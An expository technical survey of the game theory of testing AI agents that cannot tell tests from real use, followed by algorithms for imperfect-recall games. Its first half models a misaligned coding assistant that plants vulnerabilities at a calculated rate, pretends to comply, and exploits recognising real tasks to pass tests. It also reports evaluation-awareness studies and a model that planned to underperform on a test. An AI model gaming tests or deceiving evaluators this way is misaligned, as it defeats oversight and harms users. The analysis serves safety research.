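In the main example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 tasks if it never writes insecure code in the tests. The company thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has a goal of planting security vulnerabilities in real use. An aligned assistant never plants them.

Suppose first that a misaligned assistant plants vulnerabilities 1% of the time in both tests and real use. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. An assistant with a clean test record therefore has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being misaligned.

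Now suppose that the assistant chooses its own rate $p$ to maximise the expected number of vulnerabilities in real use,

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p.$$

The factor of 10,000 doesn't affect the choice, so $p$ is still $1/1001$. The assistant passes with probability 0.368 and then plants about 10 vulnerabilities in 10,000 tasks. Kovařík and colleagues report the same two figures. They don't calculate the chance that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned, but by Bayes' rule it is 0.368/1.368, or about 27%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned assistant would choose its rate strategically, although it was almost conclusive when the rate was fixed.

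The 37% depends on an easily overlooked assumption, which is that the assistant is indifferent between writing secure code in real use and not being deployed. Let $u$ be its payoff for each secure piece of code in use, when a vulnerable one is worth 1. The general solution is to write secure code with probability

$$x = \frac{1}{1-u} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1},$$

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. At $u = 0.001$, the assistant always writes secure code, because risking the deployment is no longer worthwhile. At $u = -0.01$, it plants vulnerabilities in about 1% of tasks, and its chance of passing falls below 1 in 50,000. Both changes are good for the company, so $u = 0$ is its worst case, and 37% is a poor estimate for any assistant that cares even slightly about how it spends its deployment.

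The company must also be able to recognise bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", which serves the assistant's aims somewhat less well than open misbehaviour but looks the same as good behaviour to the company. A misaligned assistant then never has a reason to comply, and the company cannot detect the pretending however many tests it runs. They warn against concluding from the simpler model that enough tests can make the harm arbitrarily small.

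### Screening and disciplining

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) names the two effects of testing an agent that can't tell a test from real use. The first is screening, where the tests expose misaligned agents before deployment. The second is disciplining, where a misaligned agent that passes the tests behaves better in real use than it would like to.

In their model, the agent has one real task. A misaligned agent gets $R$ for acting badly in it, −1 for acting well, and 0 if the human doesn't deploy it. The human gets −1 if a deployed agent acts badly and $G$ if it acts well. If the human deploys only after a perfect record, the misaligned agent acts well with probability

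$$\frac{n}{n+1} \cdot \frac{R}{R+1},$$

which is the previous formula with $u = -1/R$. With $R = 4$, this is always below 0.8, because an agent that acted well more often than that would lose by being deployed. It therefore passes 10 tests with a probability of only about 4%, and 20 tests with about 0.4%. With enough tests, the human can screen out nearly every misaligned agent.

But she may be able to do better. If $G = 1$, she gains from deploying any agent that acts well more than half the time, and the misaligned agent gains from deployment if it acts well less than 80% of the time. Suppose she promises to deploy any agent that acts well in slightly under 80% of a long series of tests. The misaligned agent will act well just often enough to qualify, and deploying it is worth almost 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to her in real use. If half of all agents are misaligned, she gets nearly 0.8 on average,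 compared with 0.5 if she deploys only the aligned ones. Such an arrangement is possible whenever $RG > 1$.

But she needs to be able to commit to it. Otherwise, if she gained by deploying agents she knew were misaligned, she would deploy them whatever the tests showed, and they would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that she can't get more than 0.5 in any multiselves equilibrium here. Two tests are enough to get her 0.5. The misaligned agent acts well half the time, and the human always deploys after two good results. She also deploys with probability 0.2 if only the second result is bad, even though this proves that the agent is misaligned, because she neither gains nor loses by deploying an agent that acts well half the time.

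### Can the human hide the number of tests instead?

If an agent with perfect recall doesn't know how many tests to expect, it can also be unsure whether a task is real. Suppose the human picks a number of tests from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and deploys the agent if it passes them all. The first task is real with probability 1/100. Waiting for a later task doesn't improve the agent's chance of acting badly in a real one, and the agent may have to act well in a real task while it waits. So a misaligned agent acts badly at once, and the human catches it 99 times in 100.

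This again requires commitment. A misaligned agent that has completed 99 tasks knows that the next is real and will act badly in it. The human knows this too, and she learns nothing from a perfect record that a misaligned agent would also have produced. If she didn't trust the agent enough to deploy it untested, she still won't want to deploy it. Working back from the last task, Chen and colleagues show that in every equilibrium with perfect recall she does no better than if she had decided without any tests. If she can't commit, tests can therefore help her only if the agent forgets earlier tasks.

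### Tests that may not take place

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives a small example in which the agent doesn't know whether it will be tested. Before deployment, a simulator runs the agent up to two times, each time with probability 4/5. In real use, the agent gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well. If it acts badly in a simulation, it gets 0. If the simulator makes a separate random decision before each simulation, the game has the following tree, in which all the agent's nodes are in one information set.

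```
Chance
├─ deploy (0.2) ──── Agent: bad 10, good 1
└─ simulate (0.8) ── Agent
     ├─ bad ──────── 0
     └─ good ─────── Chance
          ├─ deploy (0.2) ──── Agent: bad 10, good 1
          └─ simulate (0.8) ── Agent
               ├─ bad ──────── 0
               └─ good ─────── Agent: bad 10, good 1
```

If the agent acts well with probability $x$, its expected payoff is the probability of deployment times the average payoff once deployed:

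$$U(x) = (0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x^2)(10 - 9x).$$

The agent's expected payoff is highest, at about 2.43, when $x \approx 0.55$. Always acting badly gives 2, since the agent gets 10 in the fifth of cases with no simulation.

Yet always acting badly is a CDT equilibrium. Suppose the agent considers acting well just once. With probability 0.8 it is in the first simulation, and passing it would lead to immediate deployment with probability 0.2, for a gain of 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6. With probability 0.2 it is already in real use and would lose 9, an expected loss of 1.8. The change isn't worth making. Under EDT, the agent would find the better plan. (There is a third CDT equilibrium at $x \approx 0.02$, but it is a local minimum of $U$.)

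Nine certain tests would work far better than two uncertain ones. Here $u = 1/10$, and the formula from the coding example gives $x = 1$ at $n = 9$, so the agent would always act well. In the same study's larger problems, the agent faces tests in several scenarios, such as city and highway driving for an autonomous car. It may then behave perfectly in one scenario to keep its chance of misbehaving in another.

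### When both sides gain from simulation

So far the human has tested the agent at no cost. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, let one player decide whether to pay for a simulation that reveals what the other will do. In their main example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has instructed it to defect, the company takes $150,000, including all her savings. For $7,000, she can have the AI simulated first and then trust it only if it cooperates. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

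| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks away in every equilibrium. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which the company defects with probability $d$ and Alice trusts without simulating with probability $t$. She is indifferent between trusting and simulating if simulating saves her as much as it costs, so $100d = 7$ and $d = 0.07$. The company is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if $150t = 25$, so $t = 1/6$, and Alice simulates the rest of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

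As in the approval game, each side's probability depends on the other's payoffs. If a simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but the company would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%. The original equilibrium also remains, because Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation if the company is very likely to defect.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation generally helps both players when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to a better outcome. Suppose that both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action first. Then, apart from certain ties in payoffs, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that both prefer to every equilibrium of the original game, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

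In other games simulation can hurt both. Suppose two partners start a business, and one of them protects the profits with a password. If the other can simulate the first partner's choice of password, he will steal the money, so the first partner refuses to join and both lose the business. Simulation can also hurt only the player who uses it. In this game the human chooses a row and the agent a column, and the human's payoff comes first:

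| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the agent whatever the human plays, so she plays Down and gets 2, while the agent gets 1. If she always simulates the agent before moving, the agent does better by choosing Right, because she will then respond with Up. The agent then gets 2 and she gets 1.

These results assume that the simulated program is the one that will really act and that it can't distinguish the simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues expect the second condition to become harder to meet as AI agents become more capable.

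### What partial recognition does to the information set

A test rarely gives a language model exactly the same input as a real task. When the agent can partly tell the two apart, the single set T splits into several information sets. Some contain mostly test nodes and others mostly real ones, and the agent can follow a different rule in each.

Kovařík and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple version with three sets. Some inputs occur only in tests, some occur only in real use, and the rest are uninformative. A misaligned agent acts well on the first kind and badly on the second, so it only has to decide what to do with the rest. Let $a$ be the share of tests that it recognises and $b$ the share of real tasks. With the payoffs of the coding assistant ($u = 0$), it chooses $x$, its probability of acting well on uninformative inputs, to maximise

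$$\big[a + (1-a)x\big]^n \big[b + (1-b)(1-x)\big].$$

Suppose it recognises 90% of the 1,000 tests but none of the real tasks. The best plan is to misbehave on an uninformative input with probability

$$1 - x = \frac{1}{(1-a)(n+1)},$$

or about 1%. Its chance of passing is still 37%, but it now plants about 100 vulnerabilities in use instead of 10. For the company, this is as bad as running only 100 tests.

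Recognising real tasks does far more damage. If the assistant recognises no tests but some real tasks, the best plan is

$$x = \frac{n}{(n+1)(1-b)},$$

which reaches 1 as soon as $b = 1/(n+1)$. An assistant that recognises just one real task in 1,000 therefore does best to behave perfectly everywhere else. It passes every time and misbehaves only when it is certain that the task is real. If it recognises 1% of real tasks, it plants about 100 vulnerabilities, and running a few thousand more tests would change nothing.

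Chen and colleagues let the agent receive clues of any accuracy, including clues about what it did earlier. As long as every clue has some minimum chance of appearing in a test, a human who can commit to her deployment rule can still screen almost perfectly by running enough tests. This assumes that a misaligned agent loses by acting well in use. Real tasks unlike anything in the tests are therefore a bigger concern for a developer than tests that look artificial. She can add such tasks to the tests or prevent the deployed agent from receiving them.

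### Can current models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 language models can distinguish tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, covering both chats and longer coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from an evaluation. The questions were chosen to suit each model from a pool of 20. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

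The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model tested scored highest. Li and colleagues build on an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which scores reached as high as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks.

Such scores depend on how researchers collect the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that the model that produced a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Asking all models the same questions also understated some models' ability.

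The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model doing a task may never consider the question. Some models consider it unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in one set of scheming tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. These figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

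Researchers also check a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier could use these activations to separate evaluation prompts from real ones in every model tested, whatever its size or design. The separation was present before the models were trained to follow instructions, and it improved markedly with the first stage of that training. Models that represented the difference better also tended to mention it more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies recognition that a model does not put into words.

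None of these measurements provides the numbers needed for the game tree. A score of 0.89 measures how well a model ranks evaluations above real tasks on average. It doesn't show whether the model can identify a small group of real tasks with certainty. With 1,000 tests, a group of one in 1,000 real tasks would be enough to make the tests ineffective.

### Do trained models act like the agent in the tree?

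Recognising a test seems to affect a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed a model's behaviour in safety tests by altering its internal representation of being tested. So for those models, tests and real use belong in different information sets.

It is much less clear that models maximise anything over those sets. The strategic coding assistant needs information about the number of tests, the company's deployment rule and its own payoffs, and it must misbehave at a rate of almost exactly one in 1,001. If it misbehaved 1% of the time, the company would almost certainly catch it. The language model in the Confidence Game did not adjust its bluffing nearly that precisely, even though the prompt included the payoffs.

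Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an episode from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The episode is also hard to interpret as maximisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was taking a biology test and had seen documentation saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones. Its behaviour depended on what kind of test it thought it was taking, but the episode doesn't show whether it wanted to be deployed, to pass, or to do what its testers would approve of.

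Training doesn't directly reward a model for misbehaving after deployment, so the model would have to acquire that aim in some other way, for example by learning a goal that matched the intended one only during training. But a system can behave as if it were reasoning about tests without doing so. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from replicating fast by checking for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all others.

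The strategic calculation gives the company a limit on average harm even if no model performs it. The coding assistant chooses the rate that produces the most vulnerabilities on average, given its chance of being caught. That maximum is 0.368 × 10, or about 3.7. Under the company's rule, any assistant that introduces vulnerabilities at the same rate in tests and in use, whether by design or by accident, will cause at most 3.7 on average. The company can rely on this limit only if the two rates are equal, and they can differ without any scheming, for instance because real tasks are harder than the tests.

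## How are strategies computed, and how large a tree can be solved?

One can solve the approval game by hand, but a realistic tree needs a computer. Whether a computer can solve a tree depends less on the number of nodes than on what the players remember. Programs have come extremely close to an equilibrium of a two-player poker game with more than ten trillion information sets, but proving that a plan is the best one for a single forgetful agent can take most of an hour with only nine information sets.

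### The sequence form

A payoff table has a row for every pure strategy, so it grows exponentially with the number of information sets. A behavioural strategy is much shorter, but computing with it requires multiplying unknown probabilities. In the tree with the code test, for example, the probability that the agent tests and is then willing to ship after a pass is the product of two unknowns. The sequence form replaces each such product with a single unknown. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel built efficient algorithms on it in the 1990s. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, credit Romanovskii with discovering the sequence form earlier.

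A sequence is a list of the player's own actions from the root to some point. Its weight is the probability that the player takes all of them, provided that chance and the other players allow it. In the test tree, the agent can hold, ship or test at D. After a test, it can ship or hold at P if the code passes, and at F if it fails. The weights $r$ must be non-negative and satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
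r_{\text{hold}} + r_{\text{ship}} + r_{\text{test}} &= 1,\\
r_{P,\text{ship}} + r_{P,\text{hold}} &= r_{\text{test}},\\
r_{F,\text{ship}} + r_{F,\text{hold}} &= r_{\text{test}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last two lines state that the weight on testing carries over in full to whatever the agent does next. Multiplying each end point's payoff by its chance probability gives the expected payoff

$$r_{\text{ship}} + 6.3\,r_{P,\text{ship}} - 0.7\,r_{P,\text{hold}} - 6.3\,r_{F,\text{ship}} - 0.3\,r_{F,\text{hold}}.$$

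The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with very many unknowns. The maximum is 6.3 − 0.3 = 6, achieved by testing and following the result, as backward induction also found. Dividing each weight by the weight before it, such as $r_{P,\text{ship}}$ by $r_{\text{test}}$, gives the behavioural strategy.

With perfect recall, a strategy has one weight for each action at each information set, plus one for the empty sequence. The earlier agent with thirty yes-or-no decisions therefore has only 61 weights, compared with over a billion pure strategies.

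In a two-player zero-sum game, the expected payoff is linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed. Finding the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff means maximising over one player's weights while the opponent minimises over theirs. Linear programming duality converts the opponent's minimisation into a maximisation, so the two problems combine into one linear program of about the same size as the tree.

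The method fails when the agent forgets the test result. The agent must then ship with the same probability after a pass as after a fail, so the ratio of the weight on "ship" to the weight before it must be the same on both branches. This constraint isn't linear because it equates ratios of unknowns.

### Learning from regret

Linear programs for very large trees need too much memory. The usual alternative is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. CFR plays the game against itself many times and adjusts the strategy at each information set separately.

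For every action, the program keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the mixture it used. This total is called the action's regret. In the next round, the program plays only the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regrets, a rule known as regret matching. If the regrets are 3, 1 and −2, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

Suppose the three actions are worth 2, 6 and 4 in that round. The mixture earned 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3, so the regrets change by −1, 3 and 1. The new totals are 2, 4 and −1, and the next probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 0. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero after every round. Under RM+, the totals would have been 3, 1 and 0 before this round and 2, 4 and 1 after it, so the third action would be played again, with probability 1/7.

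"Counterfactual" refers to how CFR values the actions. At information set $I$, action $a$ is worth

$$v_i(a \mid I) = \sum_{h \in I} P_{-i}(h)\, U_i(\mu \mid ha),$$

where $P_{-i}(h)$ is the product of only the chance and opponent probabilities on the path to $h$. In effect, the formula assumes that the player was trying to reach $I$. The program can therefore keep improving its strategy at information sets that it currently avoids.

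Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. The average regret falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the error takes at most about four times as many rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, if each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the average strategies.

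The guarantee covers only the average strategies over all rounds. The strategies in the final round may be far from an equilibrium, because the two players can keep cycling as each responds to the other. The guarantee also doesn't extend to games with three or more players, or to games like the approval game where both sides can gain. Regret matching can still run on these games, but its averages may not approach a Nash equilibrium.

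### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It has about 14 trillion information sets after merging hands that differ only in their suits. They used CFR with the RM+ rule, and even a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average against the resulting strategy. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.)

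No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has around $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to visit. Two programs, DeepStack and Libratus, beat professionals at the two-player version. Libratus did so over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, first solved a much smaller abstraction of the game. During play, Libratus computed a more detailed solution for the part of the game it had reached. In 2019, their later program Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player version, where CFR is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

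Forgetting made these abstractions more accurate. Suppose a program can store 10,000 categories of hand for the last of four betting rounds. If it has to remember the category from every earlier round, it can use only ten categories per round, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. If it forgets the earlier categories, all 10,000 can describe the hand it holds now. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) report that several studies found forgetful abstractions outperformed those with perfect recall. In exchange, programmers gave up CFR's general guarantee, which theorists have extended only to narrow classes of forgetful games.

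Programs for larger hidden-information games have since moved further from solving the tree. Carminati and colleagues list Stratego and Diplomacy beside poker as the notable large-scale results. In Stratego, each player arranges forty pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. DeepMind trained a neural network called DeepNash through self-play, and it reached expert human level in 2022. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), Sokota and colleagues report a program that plays far above the best humans and cost a few thousand dollars to train. Meta's Cicero (2022) combines planning with a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation.

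These results are hard to compare with the one for limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues calculated how much the best possible opponent would win against their strategy. Nobody can do that calculation for games the size of Stratego, so the evidence of strength comes from matches. A program that beats every human it plays may still have a weakness that another opponent would exploit.

### Expected utility as a polynomial

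When the agent forgets, its expected utility again contains the products of action probabilities that the sequence form removed. The utility is a polynomial in these probabilities, and each path contributes a term with one factor for each decision the agent makes on it. If a path visits the same information set twice, the same probability can appear squared, as in the absentminded driver's expected utility, $4p - 3p^2$.

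The reverse is also true, because one can turn any polynomial into a decision problem. The appendix to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* does this for

$$2x^2y - 3xyz$$

with $x$, $y$ and $z$ between 0 and 1. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the agent passes through information set X twice and Y once. If it picks the second, the agent passes through X, Y and Z. At each node it goes left or right, and $x$, $y$ and $z$ are its probabilities of going left. Going left every time pays 4 on the first branch and −6 on the second, while any other path pays 0. The average is the original polynomial. (The best plan is to go left at X and Y and right at Z, for a payoff of 2.)

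An algorithm that quickly solved every forgetful decision problem would therefore also quickly maximise any polynomial of this kind, which mathematicians have good reason to think is impossible.

### How hard are the different solutions?

Finding the best plan is NP-hard even in trees only two moves deep, with one information set and no chance events. Suppose an agent picks a name from a list, forgets its choice, and picks again without knowing whether this is the first or second time. It gets 1 if the two names belong to different people who know each other, and 0 otherwise. By a 1965 theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus, an optimal plan is to choose uniformly at random from the largest group of people who all know each other. If the group has $k$ members, the plan's expected payoff is $1 - 1/k$. Computing the best expected payoff therefore gives the size of the largest such group,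 and finding that size is NP-hard.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easy in general. *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that deciding whether a target payoff is achievable is NP-hard even with an allowed error of a tenth of the payoff range. Tewolde and colleagues show that the exact problem is hard even without absentmindedness, in trees only four moves deep with two actions at each information set. Without absentmindedness, some pure strategy is optimal, but there may be exponentially many to search through.

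CDT equilibria, where the agent considers changing only its present action, are easier to find. A program can start with any strategy and repeatedly shift probability in the direction that raises expected utility fastest. Each step taken far from an equilibrium raises expected utility by at least some minimum amount, and expected utility is bounded, so the number of steps is polynomial in the inverse of the permitted error. But if the error must be tiny, such as $2^{-1000}$, this could take exponentially many steps in the number of digits of precision. The problem is then complete for CLS, the class of problems that can be solved by following a continuous slope until it levels off, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class.

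A program can search for an EDT equilibrium, where the agent considers changing what it does at every visit to an information set, by improving one information set at a time. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the program accepts only improvements of at least $\varepsilon$, it stops after at most $1/\varepsilon$ improvements. Each improvement requires finding the best mixture of actions at one information set, which is manageable when there are few actions. With many actions, this can be as hard as the problem with the list of names, because the agent in that problem has a single information set, so its EDT equilibria are its best plans.

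With several players, the program may have to determine whether there is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player has a better alternative. Even checking one candidate is NP-hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* places the existence question one level above NP, so it would probably stay hard even for a program that could solve any NP problem instantly. The same holds for EDT equilibria. CDT equilibria always exist, and finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary payoff table. Probably no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, but path-following methods often work in practice. Removing chance events makes none of these problems easier in general, because an absentminded player can supply the randomness.

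*Imperfect-Recall Games* raises the question of whether CDT is the better decision theory for agents with limited computing power. CDT's only advantage in this comparison is that it requires less computation. In the example with the two file formats, the easily found equilibrium could be worse than the best plan by any factor.

### Forgetting what one did

Some kinds of forgetting do not make it hard to compute a strategy for a lone agent. One is A-loss recall, in which a player may forget which action it took but never forgets anything it observed. Formally, if two nodes in the same information set have different personal histories, those histories first differ because the player took different actions at the same earlier information set.

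The file-format example meets this condition, because in the second session the agent knows everything except which format it chose in the first. One can solve such a problem by restoring the agent's memory, finding a best pure plan by working backwards, and copying that plan into the original tree. Under a pure plan, the agent takes only one action at each information set, so it can reach at most one of the nodes that differ only in its earlier actions, and it can infer those actions from its plan.

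The agent that lost the test result doesn't have A-loss recall, because it forgot something it had seen. But its decision to ship or hold at L doesn't depend on the result, so we can redraw the tree with that decision before the test result arrives, keeping the payoffs the same. In the redrawn tree, the agent has A-loss recall, because it sees the result when it writes the log entry but has forgotten whether it chose to ship.

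Gimbert and colleagues developed this idea of reordering actions and gave a polynomial-time test for when it works. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob roll a die with faces 0, 1 and 2, and then each chooses heads or tails. They win if their choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. Alice can tell whether the roll is 2 but can't tell 0 from 1, and Bob sees nothing. Treated as one forgetful player, the pair lacks A-loss recall if Alice moves first but has it if Bob does. In either order, they can win two-thirds of the time by always matching.

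Gimbert and colleagues also prove that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall. The equivalent game can be exponentially larger, so it can still be hard to solve because of the size of its tree.

When a player with A-loss recall faces an opponent who remembers everything, computing the forgetful player's best guaranteed payoff is NP-hard, but computing the opponent's takes polynomial time.

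### Teams

The example of Alice and Bob illustrates why a team whose members share payoffs but cannot communicate is equivalent to one forgetful player. Carminati and colleagues use this equivalence to solve games between two such teams, as in bridge or in poker with colluding players.

They replace each team with an imaginary coordinator that never forgets. The coordinator doesn't see the members' private information, so it tracks the set of nodes where the team might be and issues an instruction for each information set the team might have reached. Alice's instruction could be "heads on 2, tails otherwise". The result is a zero-sum game with perfect recall, so CFR and linear programming work again.

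The new game can be enormous, because the coordinator has to choose a combination of instructions at every step. Let $b$ be the largest number of actions at any information set, $d$ the depth of the tree, and $k$ a measure of how much the team members know that their teammates don't. In the worst case, the number of nodes grows like $b^{dk}$. Many of them represent the same situation reached by different routes, and merging these reduces the size to about

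$$N\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

if the team's own tree has $N$ nodes. For a tree with two actions at each of ten steps and $k = 3$, the first expression is about a billion and the second about 166,000. In experiments on standard team games, the merged version was much faster than earlier methods when $k$ was small.

The method finds mixed strategies, so the team must be able to agree on a random plan before play and remember it, like the shooter who tosses one coin for both picks. It also assumes that players always know how many moves have taken place. This rules out absentmindedness, so the method doesn't cover the driver or an agent that can't tell whether it has been tested before.

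### A benchmark for forgetful agents

For problems that do include absentmindedness, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compares several algorithms on 61 problems, with trees of 86 to about 23 million nodes. The problems come from three families:

- In simulation problems, a developer may test an agent several times before deploying it, and the agent can't tell the tests from real use.
- In detection problems, an agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable candidates and must forget every unsuitable one it checks. On a grid this is like playing Battleship without remembering one's misses.
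- In random problems, the computer generates the tree, the information sets and payoffs between 0 and 1.

Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, searches for the best plan and stops when it has proved that no other plan is better. The other methods look only for a CDT equilibrium. Projected gradient descent moves the action probabilities a small step in the direction of greatest improvement, then adjusts them so that they still add up to 1. AMSGrad also adapts its step sizes to past gradients. The study introduces regret matching as another method for this kind of problem.

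It had to separate regret matching from CFR. CFR's formula assumes that the player acted so as to reach the present information set, but an absentminded player might reach the same set once or several times, so the assumption has no clear meaning. The study instead applies regret matching to the slope of expected utility, which equals the CDT value of each action. A program can compute all the slopes in one pass down the tree and one pass back up. It then uses the last strategy it reaches, where CFR would use the average. (For a forgetful agent, averaging can be disastrous. The average of "left both times" and "right both times" is a coin toss at each decision, which fails half the time.)

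Each run was limited to 6,000 steps and four hours, or twelve hours for three of the largest detection problems. A run counted as converged if the possible gain remaining under the CDT test was at most one millionth. Every method except Gurobi started from twelve random strategies, and the study reports the median. The last column of the table shows how often each method matched or beat every other method's value.

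| Method | Converged | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |

AMSGrad's figure of 98.4% (60 of 61 problems) somewhat overstates its performance, because the researchers tried 27 combinations of settings on each problem and kept the one that converged fastest. For gradient descent, they kept the best of four step sizes. Regret matching has no settings to tune, so it needs no such search.

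Gurobi finished 17 problems. It failed on every simulation problem above 100,000 nodes and every other problem above 20,000 nodes. On the largest random tree, RM+ converged in 23 minutes, while gradient descent took over three and a half hours.

When the study appeared, nobody had proved that regret matching works in this setting. Anagnostides and colleagues have since shown that a version of RM+ always reaches an approximate CDT equilibrium, while plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

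### Why convergence is not optimality

Gurobi converges only when it has proved that its plan is optimal. The other methods converge when no single change of action would improve the plan, which can be true even of a poor plan. On a detection problem with about ten million nodes, AMSGrad converged after an hour and a half to a plan worth 24.47. RM+ hadn't converged when its run ended, but its plan was worth 24.76.

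In the study's main-text results, the local methods reached the optimal value whenever Gurobi had established it, but the full results include exceptions. On a random problem with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi took 25 minutes to prove that the optimal value is 0.53, while the local methods stopped at about 0.50 within seconds.

The loss can be far greater. The study constructs a family of problems that includes

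$$f(x) = 10x^{40} - 2x^{20} + 0.1, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,$$

where $x$ is the agent's probability of choosing one of two actions at a single information set. At $x = 1$ the plan is worth 8.1. But the function falls until $x$ reaches about 0.89 and rises only after that. A program that starts at a random point and moves uphill will therefore end at $x = 0$, with a payoff of 0.1, about 89% of the time.

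Regret matching can also get stuck at a bad plan. If there are two actions, only one can have positive regret after the first round, so the program puts all its probability on that action. For the payoff $f(x) = 16x^2(1-x)^2$, this jump takes it from almost any starting point to $x = 0$ or $x = 1$, where the payoff and slope are both 0, so it stays there. Gradient descent with small steps would reach the maximum at $x = 1/2$. In another of the study's examples, the same kind of jump takes regret matching to the best plan, while gradient descent gets stuck.

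On every simulation problem, by contrast, gradient descent, AMSGrad and RM+ reached the same value. The earlier example with up to two simulations suggests why. Always acting badly is a CDT equilibrium in that example, but a program that climbs in small steps would end at it only if it started below about $x = 0.02$. From the other 98% of starting points, it would reach the best plan.

### Proving that a plan is best

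Local methods can't tell whether the plan they have found is the best one. To prove that, one needs an upper limit on what every plan can earn. For the absentminded driver, a little algebra provides it:

$$\tfrac43 - (4p - 3p^2) = 3\left(p - \tfrac23\right)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so no value of $p$ can earn more than 4/3, and $p = 2/3$ earns exactly that.

Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) automate this kind of proof in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*. Their program finds the smallest number $t$ for which $t$ minus the expected utility can be written as a sum of squares plus terms that can't be negative for valid probabilities. If this upper bound is too high, the program is rerun with polynomials of higher degree. The bounds approach the true optimum, and for almost all payoffs they reach it after finitely many runs. Without absentmindedness,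 a version of the method restricted to pure strategies needs a degree that depends only on the number of information sets.

With several players, the method either finds a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies or eventually proves that none exists. The penalty shoot-out has no such equilibrium, and no local method can prove that a game has none.

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with projected gradient descent on random one-player problems with three actions per information set. Their method certified the optimum in every problem they report. Depending on problem size, an average of 71% to 88% of gradient descent's starting points led to the optimum, but only about 1% did on the hardest problems. At that rate, 100 random starts would all miss the optimum more than a third of the time.

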